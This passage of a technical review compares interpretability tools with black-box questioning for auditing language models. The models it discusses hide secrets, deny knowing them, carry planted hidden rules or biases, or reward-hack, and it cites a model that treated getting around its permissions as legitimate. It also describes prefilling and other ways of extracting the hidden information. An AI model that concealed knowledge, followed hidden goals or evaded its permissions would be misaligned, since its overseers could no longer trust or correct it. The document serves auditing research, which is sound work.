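*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared black-box and white-box methods on a narrower task. Each target model acts on a single fact but denies knowing it. The auditor, a smaller language model, has to guess the fact from one exchange with the target and the output of one method. It is told what kind of secret to look for.

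| Secret | Auditor's task | Result when users demanded the secret directly |
|---|---|---|
| A word that the model gives hints about | One guess | All methods were largely ineffective |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Five guesses, with the closest one counting | Black-box methods won, with over 90% success |
| The user's gender | Choose male or female | Black-box methods won, with over 90% success |

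The successful black-box methods were prefilling and a form of user sampling. The researchers also showed the target many conversations in which an assistant reveals its secrets, added noise to its activations, and sampled more randomly, but these had little effect. White-box readings from the logit lens and autoencoders improved on the transcript alone in the second and third settings, but less than prefilling did.

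One proposed explanation for this, which also bears on AuditBench, is that a model can refuse a direct demand without recalling the secret, so its activations contain the secret only some of the time. In the first setting, training had also strongly suppressed the English word, and variants of the black-box methods that asked for the word in another language did notably better.

A second test used ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for lifestyle advice, where the answers already contain clues. White-box readings raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readings from the original model, before it had learned the secret, gave no benefit except a slight one on encoded instructions, which that model could already partly decode. This control is good evidence that the useful information came from the planted secret. But the test included no black-box method, so it shows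 only that the readings add something to a single transcript, and asking the target another question might have added more.

Cywiński and colleagues made a reasonable effort to help the white-box side. They divided the small auditor's work into stages because 200 feature descriptions could overwhelm it. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of features, as expected when the secret is a word or a gender. The larger limitation, for both sides, is that the auditor never held a conversation with the target. The researchers acknowledge that a person or a capable model might get the secret just by talking to the target for several turns. An investigator that can do this, like the one in AuditBench, is a stronger baseline than a single transcript.

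In an earlier draft, the white-box methods looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers later concluded that this was unrealistic because they had trained the models only on conversations about the secret, which biased the activations towards it at all times. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data, and the results above come from the retrained models.

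### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measures how strong this bias can be. It studies 33 model organisms, including some with planted false beliefs and some that keep a word secret. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with the original in three steps.

1. Run both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
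2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference at each position.
3. Convert the average difference into likely tokens, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model then writes.

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the results often reveal what the fine-tuning was about. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its difference produced tokens such as "cat" and "kitty".

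The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and compared its performance with that of agents that could only chat with the two models. The agent with the activation differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. No white-box tool in AuditBench had nearly as large a lead.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could learn to favour that subject regardless of the input. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* gives similar evidence from the weights. Its abstract reports that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are concentrated along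 a dominant direction in the weight differences.

The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model could help an auditor. Suppose a company adapts an open model for customer service and a regulator wants to know what the adaptation changed. The regulator has the original model for comparison, and the trace would be a real effect of the adaptation. But it would be a mistake to expect the same success with a fault that arose during broad training, because the fault has no single subject and there may be no clean version of the model to subtract.

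The same artefact may have affected AuditBench. Its white-box tools helped mainly on models trained on documents. Those documents all concerned the hidden behaviour, whereas half of the conversations used to train the other models were ordinary. But black-box tools also did best on the document-trained models, so these models may be easier to audit by any method.

### The same behaviour from different training

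In AuditBench, models trained differently also vary in how strongly they show their behaviour, and a stronger behaviour is easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it at rates within 6 percentage points of a reference model.

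How well the white-box methods worked still varied widely with the training method, the quirk, the underlying model and how the researchers generated the data. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to interpret, but two kinds of model were often harder to interpret than the rest.

To make one kind of model, the researchers altered part of the data that the original developers had used to teach their model which answers people prefer. The model then learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage, which is closer to how an accidental fault might arise. They made the other kind by distillation, training a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Distilled models were generally much harder to interpret. If accidental faults in real models resemble either kind, benchmarks built from ordinary fine-tuning overstate how well white-box tools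 will find them.

We cannot tell from this work whether white-box tools beat black-box ones. The researchers deliberately chose models whose quirks were hard to recognise from a sample of ordinary answers, and excluded a group of models that failed this check. That was sensible for comparing training methods, but selecting models this way would bias a comparison of white-box and black-box tools against the black-box ones.

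Training can also weaken black-box methods by taking away a model's ability to explain itself. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, more aggressive treatment for young patients, or lower doses for Asian patients. They trained the models on answers alone, leaving the reasoning to develop as it would in the original model. An agent then tried to identify the bias in each of 163 models, with or without white-box tools, and a judge scored its description from 1 to 5.

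Success without white-box tools depended heavily on how often a model's written reasoning openly used the patient's race, gender or age (rank correlation 0.79). Some of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases, since race was the easiest to find and age the hardest. Even so, reading the reasoning is a strong baseline when the reasoning is informative, but it is useless if training has removed that reasoning. In Pando, a set of models with planted decision rules, some models had learned to give one-word answers and offered no reasons even when asked.

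How much the white-box tools helped depended on the bias. All three tools (honesty steering, an autoencoder and a variant of the logit lens) helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. An experiment with only one of these biases could have found that honesty steering helps or that it hurts, depending on which bias it used.

General damage to a model can also make white-box tools less effective. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. So poor training can make a white-box tool look better, by leaving a trace, or worse, by degrading the model. This is only a correlation, and its direction varied in the medical models. The white-box tool revealed less about models with the gender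 bias when they chatted better, but more about models with the race bias when they had better medical knowledge.

Minder and colleagues recommend adding unrelated chat data to remove the trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against it unless there is a specific need, because in all six of their comparisons it made the model's reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one chat dataset, for example, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% in the original model. Their medical models had almost no readable trace before chat data was added, so they had little to gain from it. A tester can follow both recommendations by measuring the trace first and adding chat data only when there is one.

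Mistakes in the training data can also affect the comparison. After the first release of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that 11.2% of the examples for KTO had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The affected models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply, which is close to what user sampling is designed to elicit. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts the researchers sampled, nearly all from KTO models. They found the fault by searching the investigation transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted, which any tester can do. After they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, the baseline fell from about 37% to 35.5%, and the scaffolded black-box tools were still ahead.

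### What the investigator reads beforehand

The text that accompanies a tool can change an audit even if the tool itself contributes nothing. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave extra material to the model that invents scenarios in Petri. They then measured, on a scale from 1 to 10, how strongly the target showed a specified behaviour, using four pairings of auditor and target.

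For reward hacking, access to an unrelated codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In the other two pairings, scores were already near the minimum. Transcripts of the target attempting impossible coding tasks raised the score in all four pairings, in one of them from 1.7 to 6.1.

The transcripts came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the coding tasks, and the researchers got most of the increase when they supplied the abstract without any transcripts. The auditors had apparently learned mainly what kind of situation to construct, rather than how the target had behaved in the past. The effect of the transcripts also disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

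These auditors knew which behaviour to provoke, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a search for an unknown one. Comparisons of tools carry the same risk, because an interpretability tool usually comes with an explanation of what it detects and how to follow up its output, and that explanation may suggest better questions. An agent that has only ordinary chat should therefore get the same advice about what to look for, and the tester should add a condition in which the agent reads the tool's instructions but never sees its output. Slater and colleagues ran a version of that condition and found that a single paragraph mostly reproduced the effect they would otherwise have credited to the transcripts.

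## Testing whether the gain comes from the model's internals

An agent with an interpretability tool can beat an agent without one for reasons unrelated to the model's internals. The tool's instructions may suggest better questions, or its output may repeat something the other agent could have learned by asking the model. Testers can check for this by giving the baseline agent everything the tool user can read except the tool's output. If the baseline then does as well as the tool user, the output added nothing. They can also keep the tool but remove the information from its output, for instance by running it on a network with random weights. If the tool still helps as much, the gain didn't come from that information.

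### The elicitation confounder

Suppose a model approves loans by a hidden rule, and an agent discovers the rule with a sparse autoencoder. If the model would have stated its rule when asked, the agent didn't need the autoencoder. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "elicitation confounder" for the error of crediting a white-box tool with information that black-box questioning would also have given.

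Their experiment controls what a model reveals when asked. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to planted rules. Each input has ten fields (for a car, these include brand, price and condition), and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A simple rule might be to buy any used car. They kept only the models that followed their planted rule on more than 95% of validation inputs.

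A third of the models also learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a different rule that shares no fields with the real one. The rest learned to give only the answer.

The agents had to predict each model's answers to 90 inputs after seeing its answers to ten others. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the new inputs. One agent received only the ten examples. Another also received the model's explanations, which the researchers obtained by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because". Each of the others received the examples and the output of one interpretability tool on the same inputs.

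### How much a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool's output can improve such predictions:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

- D is the transcript of queries and answers, in this case the ten examples.
- V is the model's verbal explanation.
- W is the tool's output.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it.
- Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees X and the items in brackets.
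- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats.

If a tool's output contains 0.005 nats of new information about the answer, the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(½ × 0.005) = √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the output contains no new information, the tool cannot raise that accuracy.

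The proof uses the best possible predictor, which always picks the likelier answer. If p is the probability of "yes" given D, V and X, this predictor is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Seeing W changes p to q, so the tool can raise accuracy by at most the average of |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this average based on how much information W adds about the answer.

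New information does not always improve accuracy. Suppose the probability p that the answer is "yes" is 0.7, and the tool's output moves it to 0.8 half the time and to 0.6 the other half. The best guess is "yes" in both cases, so accuracy stays at 70%. The limit on the accuracy gain is also loose, since 0.005 nats is less than a hundredth of the information in a fair coin toss but still allows a gain of 5 percentage points. The limit is most useful when the tool adds no information, because the possible gain is then zero.

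Zhong and colleagues infer that any improvement from a tool must come from information beyond the transcript and the explanation. That is true only for an ideal predictor. A real agent may miss something that the ten examples imply, and a tool's output could improve the agent's accuracy by helping it notice this, without adding new information. To rule this out, a tester needs a baseline that makes better use of the same examples.

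### What each agent gained

Zhong and colleagues included such a baseline, which uses neither a language model nor model internals. It generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts by majority vote among the rest. The table gives the accuracy of each method, averaged over 240 models per column.

| What the agent had | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
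|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Examples and autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
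| Vote over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching is a variant of gradient attribution that changes how the gradient passes back through the network. Circuit tracing maps which internal features influence which others as the model produces its answer.

Asking the model works best when its explanations are true. When they are false, an agent that reads them does worse than one that ignores them, and names fields from the false rule more often than chance. Relevance patching beat using the examples alone in every column, by 4.7 points where the models gave no explanations. The logit lens, autoencoder features and circuit tracing never beat the examples alone by more than half a point.

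The vote over decision trees makes the gain from relevance patching look smaller. Where the models gave false explanations, relevance patching and the vote differ by 0.2 points, and each average has a margin of error of about 2 points. However, the vote had an advantage that belongs in the prior-knowledge row of the ledger. It assumed the rule was a decision tree, while the prompt for the language-model agents mentioned only a pattern or rule. It also took its possible thresholds from the test inputs. A fairer comparison would include the form of the rule in every agent's prompt. It could also give the vote the relevance scores, so that trees using high-scoring fields counted for more.

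The fields that each agent named give better evidence that relevance patching supplied new information. Zhong and colleagues scored these with F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrongly named ones. Without explanations, relevance patching reached 78.4%, against 61.6% for the examples alone and 68.0% for the vote over trees. The agent with relevance patching often identified the fields that mattered but could not work out the exact thresholds from ten examples, so its predictions improved less than its choice of fields.

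More examples can partly replace the tool. With only three examples, relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the examples-only agent in the columns without true explanations, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. The tool is therefore most useful to someone who can send the model only a few queries, or who has to use queries somebody else chose.

Also, no agent in the table received both the model's explanations and a tool's output, although the mathematical limit covers that combination. The results therefore show that asking the model beats relevance patching when its explanations are true, but not whether using both would work better than asking alone.

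### Why gradients helped and autoencoders did not

In Pando, the gradients measure how sensitive the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is to each field, which is close to measuring how much the field matters to the decision. An autoencoder feature instead indicates what the model represents, and a model represents a car's brand whether or not the brand affects its answer.

In one example, the model recommended any used car. Relevance patching gave its highest score to the car's condition. An autoencoder readout for the same input listed features for affirmative answers, specific car models and the BMW brand. A few features were related to condition, but an agent could not tell whether a feature was active because that detail affected the recommendation or only because the prompt mentioned it.

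Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on 80 models that had learned rules about cars. They used each method to score the importance of each field, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from which field was being scored and how much came from whether that field was in the rule.

| Method | Variation explained by which field it was | Further variation explained by being in the rule |
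|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, selected by gradients | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The last row suggests that combining an autoencoder with gradients lost the information that the gradients alone provided. Scores from relevance patching and plain gradients classified fields as inside or outside the rule with an AUROC above 0.79 for every field. The autoencoder scores had an average AUROC of about 0.5, the same as guessing.

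The autoencoders came from the original Gemma model, so they may have fitted the fine-tuned versions poorly. The researchers mixed general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original, but this made no significant difference to the autoencoders' results. They also had Claude Code try 78 variants of the agent over about 25 hours. Claude Code found improvements of one or two points over relevance patching, but discarded its attempts to use autoencoder features.

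The task suits gradients because each field is a few known words in the input, so an agent can add up the scores of those words. If a rule depended on something the model had to infer, such as whether a customer sounded experienced, there might be no particular words to score.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Planted rules provide a known answer, but real behaviour may have different kinds of causes. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it. They used it to compare interpretability tools in *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026.

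A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function randomNum, whose inputs were named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the inputs a and b, the error appeared in one of 30 responses, so the names had caused the error.

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users. A language model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt and sampling again. Each test becomes a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the cases in between. The false claims are still plausible, because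 the investigating model chose those edits to test as possible causes.

A second language model then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, this predictor gets no tool output. Tool users see the same conversation and can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Each tool had previously helped auditors find planted behaviour. The tools may only read the model's activations, so no predictor can run the experiment that defines the answer.

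The table gives the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or with a model that reasons before answering.

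Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to improve the tools' results. They allowed between 2 and 10 calls, and let each autoencoder call read between 16 and 64 tokens. The difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. For short conversations, they also gave the predictor the natural-language autoencoder's description of every token at once. They had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. None of this helped, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the result.

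### What the predictors did with the tools

The predictors used what the tools returned. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. This lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. A test containing only false claims, where the edit made no difference, would have shown a 7-point gain. Testers should include both kinds of claim and report accuracy on each, to distinguish better judgement from a general shift towards one answer.

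Part of the problem is that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions rarely identify causes. A judge found an explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Looser clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they contained some information. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, presumably because the predictor could already find the same clues in the conversation.

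In one case where the tool helped, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that generate text from those that don't. The predictor lowered the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25, and the reminder made no difference to Gemma's recommendation.

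In another case, Gemma had to look up a channel's goals on the streaming site Twitch and entered the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor that was given them wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. The transcript-only predictor found the name nowhere else in the prompt and correctly predicted that the change would matter.

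A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about these results, asked whether the tools more often suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones. The shift towards "no effect" cannot settle this, because a predictor may give that answer either when a tool's output contains no sign of the real cause or when, as with the streamers, it suggests a different one. The commenter also wondered whether many of these behaviours come from simple patterns in the training data. For example, if most lists of television shows start with the best one, a model might favour the first item without much internal processing for a tool to detect.

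### Whether the result applies to system cards

Anthropic often uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on testing new models. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, give several reasons why the tools might be more useful in that setting.

Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer representations inside the model. They also tend to make claims about what a model believed rather than what it would have done under a different prompt. Finally, they can focus on cases where a tool returned something unusually specific or surprising, while CHIVE measures the average case.

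These reasons are plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues point out a problem with the one about beliefs. A system card might report that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise, which is a causal claim about the belief's effect on behavior. CHIVE does not support using these tools to judge such effects. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on tool output as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

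They also observe that most system-card case studies don't include a transcript-only reference, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added. This would be easy to fix. Before anyone looks at the tool's output, a person or agent who has read only the transcript could write down the likely explanations. The system card could then list the tool's new findings separately from those that only confirmed an explanation already written down.

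One of the paper's authors, apparently Marks, commented on the forum post that he considered the test fair. He had thought the tools could plausibly help, so the result made him less confident in them. But he had never expected them to be most useful here, because the correct answers come from prompt edits that anyone can make. He was more hopeful about cases where such edits are difficult, such as finding out whether a model held back from serious harm only because it recognised a test.

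This is a reasonable distinction, but where behavioural tests are impractical, it is also hard to check whether a tool's answer is right. Most of the evidence that these tools work comes from models with planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to detect because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the causes in CHIVE are parts of the prompt, so the concepts involved do not stand out. We do not know which kind of case a model that secretly recognises a test would resemble.

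### Guessing the cause from a description

Some researchers value interpretability tools as a source of ideas rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues also tested this use, with an even simpler baseline. They described four behaviours whose causes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had discovered with a natural-language autoencoder, leaving out the causes. They then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predated the discoveries, for five possible explanations, and repeated this ten times for each.

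For every behaviour, both models included the reported cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Opus 4.1 guessed this cause first in nine of ten attempts.

Four cases are limited evidence. The person who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have included details that pointed towards them. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is correct. But the result weakens the argument that the autoencoder was needed to think of these explanations. Researchers who make that argument about a new discovery could run the same test before announcing it.

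A similar check applies to the claim that a model can describe its own workings because it has special access to them. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The models could therefore have learned to make these predictions entirely from the training data.

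### Descriptions that repeat the input

A tool that describes activations in words raises another problem, because it is a language model with its own knowledge. Suppose a target model processes a sentence about the United States, and a second model is given the activations and outputs that the currency is the dollar. The second model may have decoded "dollar" from the activations, or it may have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

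*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such tools on six sets of facts of this kind. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into another model while that model processes a question. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which works much like an activation oracle, trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. For the baseline, the same underlying model received the original text and the question, but no activations.

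| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The figures are average accuracies. LIT beat the baseline on some sets, such as the one about athletes' sports when tested with Llama, but had no advantage overall. The scoring also favoured the tools, because it counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the text-only model tended to give long replies.

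Another of the researchers' tests supports the idea that the tools mainly recover the input. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. This second model matched or beat LIT on four of the six sets.

Li and colleagues tested whether the tools could report information that was only in the target model. They invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained the target on their biographies. The second model had not been trained on these biographies, so it could answer correctly only by reading the target's activations. Both tools got every question wrong.

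Failing this test would be stronger evidence against the tools if the test also established that the activations contained the answers. The researchers confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, but a model may know something without representing it when a tool reads its activations. In a related experiment with more people and at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe averaged only about 25% accuracy across the six attributes.

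The reverse experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained the second model on the biographies but used a target that had no information about the people in them. If LIT reported only what was in the target, it should have done no better than guessing, and worse than with a target that had the information. Instead, it averaged 27%, compared with 24% when the target had the information, so these scores don't measure what information the target contains.

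### Keeping the tool and removing the information

Another kind of check keeps the whole tool but removes the knowledge it is supposed to find. In the classic case, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. They also trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels, so that a network could memorise its training images but learn nothing general about birds or dogs. In both tests, some types of saliency map looked much the same as they did for a normally trained network. Plain gradients did change, so the check can distinguish between tools of the same general kind.

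For probes, the worry is that the probe learns the task by itself. A flexible probe with enough examples might memorise that "dog" is a noun even if the language model's activations say nothing about grammar beyond which word is present. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no connection with grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define

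selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose one probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 92%, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its success is better evidence about the model because its selectivity is 26 points, compared with 5 for the first probe. Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from comparing layers. Hewitt and Liang found that in the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

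The control matters when researchers use the probe's accuracy to support a claim about what the language model represents. Someone who only wants a working monitor may not mind how much the probe learned by itself. Even high selectivity does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers have applied two versions of this check to sparse autoencoders, one of which replaces the language model with a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders reconstructed activations about equally well. Their features also received similar interpretability scores, which usually measure how well a written label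 predicts when a feature is active.

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to the word "dog", and a label saying so would be accurate. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are and routinely including a random network as a baseline.

Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoders from a trained Pythia-1B with those from a version with random weights. The trained model's autoencoders did much better when a classifier had to work from a few features, and when researchers used features to remove a misleading cue. They scored only slightly higher on interpretability. The random network's autoencoders scored higher on a test of whether removing the features for one category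 leaves classifiers for other categories intact. A tie with a random network can therefore come from a fault in the measure rather than the tool, so testers should check that a measure can tell trained networks from random ones before using it to rank tools.

The other version keeps the trained language model and makes part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions for rebuilding the activation. Korznikov and colleagues froze one of these parts at random values and trained the rest. When they replaced a model's activations with the reconstructions, the partly frozen autoencoders did only modestly worse than fully trained ones. A variant that allowed small adjustments to the decoder closely matched ordinary autoencoders and sometimes beat them. When a classifier could use only five features,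 freezing lowered performance by about 3% to 8%.

If nearly random directions do almost as well as learned ones, good reconstruction and classification are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. The result shows only that learning the directions contributed little to these scores. The autoencoders with nearly random directions may still contain information about the model, because they received real activations and some of their parts were trained.

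### Choosing what to remove

Every control of this kind leaves something in place, and a tester has to know what. The table lists controls for several common tools.

| Tool | Control | What the control still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The same method on a network with random weights | The image and the network's structure |
| Probe | The same probe trained on random word labels | The identity of each word |
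| Steering vector | A random vector of the same length | The general disturbance to the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | An autoencoder trained on a random network | The words of the text |
| Sparse autoencoder | Random feature directions on the real model | The model's real activations |
| Tool that describes activations | A target model without the relevant knowledge | The text and the tool's own knowledge |

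For an agent that uses a tool, the closest equivalent is to have the tool return output from another case, in the usual format. In Pando, a tester could run relevance patching on a model with a different rule and give those scores to the agent. This would show whether the gain depends on the particular model, but it could also make the real tool look too good. The swapped scores would mislead the agent about which fields matter, and it might do worse than with no scores. The difference in performance between real and swapped scores would then include the harm from the false scores as well as the benefit of the true ones.

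As in audits, the comparison also needs an agent that receives only the tool's instructions. If this agent scores 75%, the agent with real output scores 80% and the agent with swapped output scores 68%, then the real output adds 5 points. Reporting only the difference between real and swapped output would overstate the gain as 12 points.

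## Equal tuning, statistics and reporting

A gain that remains after these controls can still come from unequal effort or from chance. If a team spends three weeks adjusting its autoencoder and ten minutes writing the baseline prompt, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra tuning. If the team tries enough versions of the autoencoder, one of them will probably beat the prompt by luck.

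### Giving both sides the same effort

*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for testing algorithms, recommends giving every approach the same configuration budget. The tester first has to choose what to equalise. Variants are easy to count, but trying a new prompt may cost a few cents and trying a new autoencoder setting a hundred dollars. Capping several things at once is safer, for instance 20 variants, ten hours of work and $500 of API calls for each side, with tuning stopped when any one cap is reached.

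Both sides should also search in the same way.

1. Set aside a development set, and a test set that nobody scores until the end.
2. List what each side may vary. For a prompt this could be the wording and the examples, and for a tool the layer, the strength and the instructions for reading its output.
3. Have the same person or agent propose variants for both sides and score them on the development set.
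4. When the budget runs out, freeze the best variant of each and run both on the test set once.

If the search finds a useful instruction unrelated to the tool, such as checking every suspicion twice, the baseline agent should get it too.

The development set should contain different cases from the test set, which in an audit means different behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their AuditBench tools on 12 models with six of the 14 behaviours. Their published averages appear to include these models, since the results for deferring to mistaken users, one of the six behaviours, cover all four versions of it. White-box tools gained 6.7 points on the 14 models that learned from documents and then had ordinary fine-tuning, six of which were development models. They lost ground on the KTO models, none of which were used in development. The different training may explain this, but separate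 results for the other eight models in the first group would help readers judge.

The stated budget may also differ from what each method used. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three automated machine-learning systems that were given the same time limit, but only two enforced it as a hard limit. Reporting how long each system ran is enough to reveal this. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), which re-tuned models of physical simulations, recommends including the budget in the claim, for example by reporting the error after at most 12 hours of a specified search.

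Tuning on the test set may do less harm than its reputation suggests if every model is tuned this way. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* and found that it inflated scores by a real but often small amount and hardly changed the ranking of models. But when only the tool's developers have seen the test set, only the tool's scores are inflated.

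### Signs of poor tuning in a published paper

A baseline is probably under-tuned if the paper reports a full search over the tool's settings but shows only one prompt, without saying how many others the researchers tried. Another sign is that an easy change improves the baseline a lot. In AuditBench, for example, scaffolding added about 17 points to prefilling. Readers who can rerun the baseline can check by doubling its budget and seeing whether the score jumps.

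The headline figure also depends on what the result is compared with. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports a piece of optimised code that ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive version it started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline.

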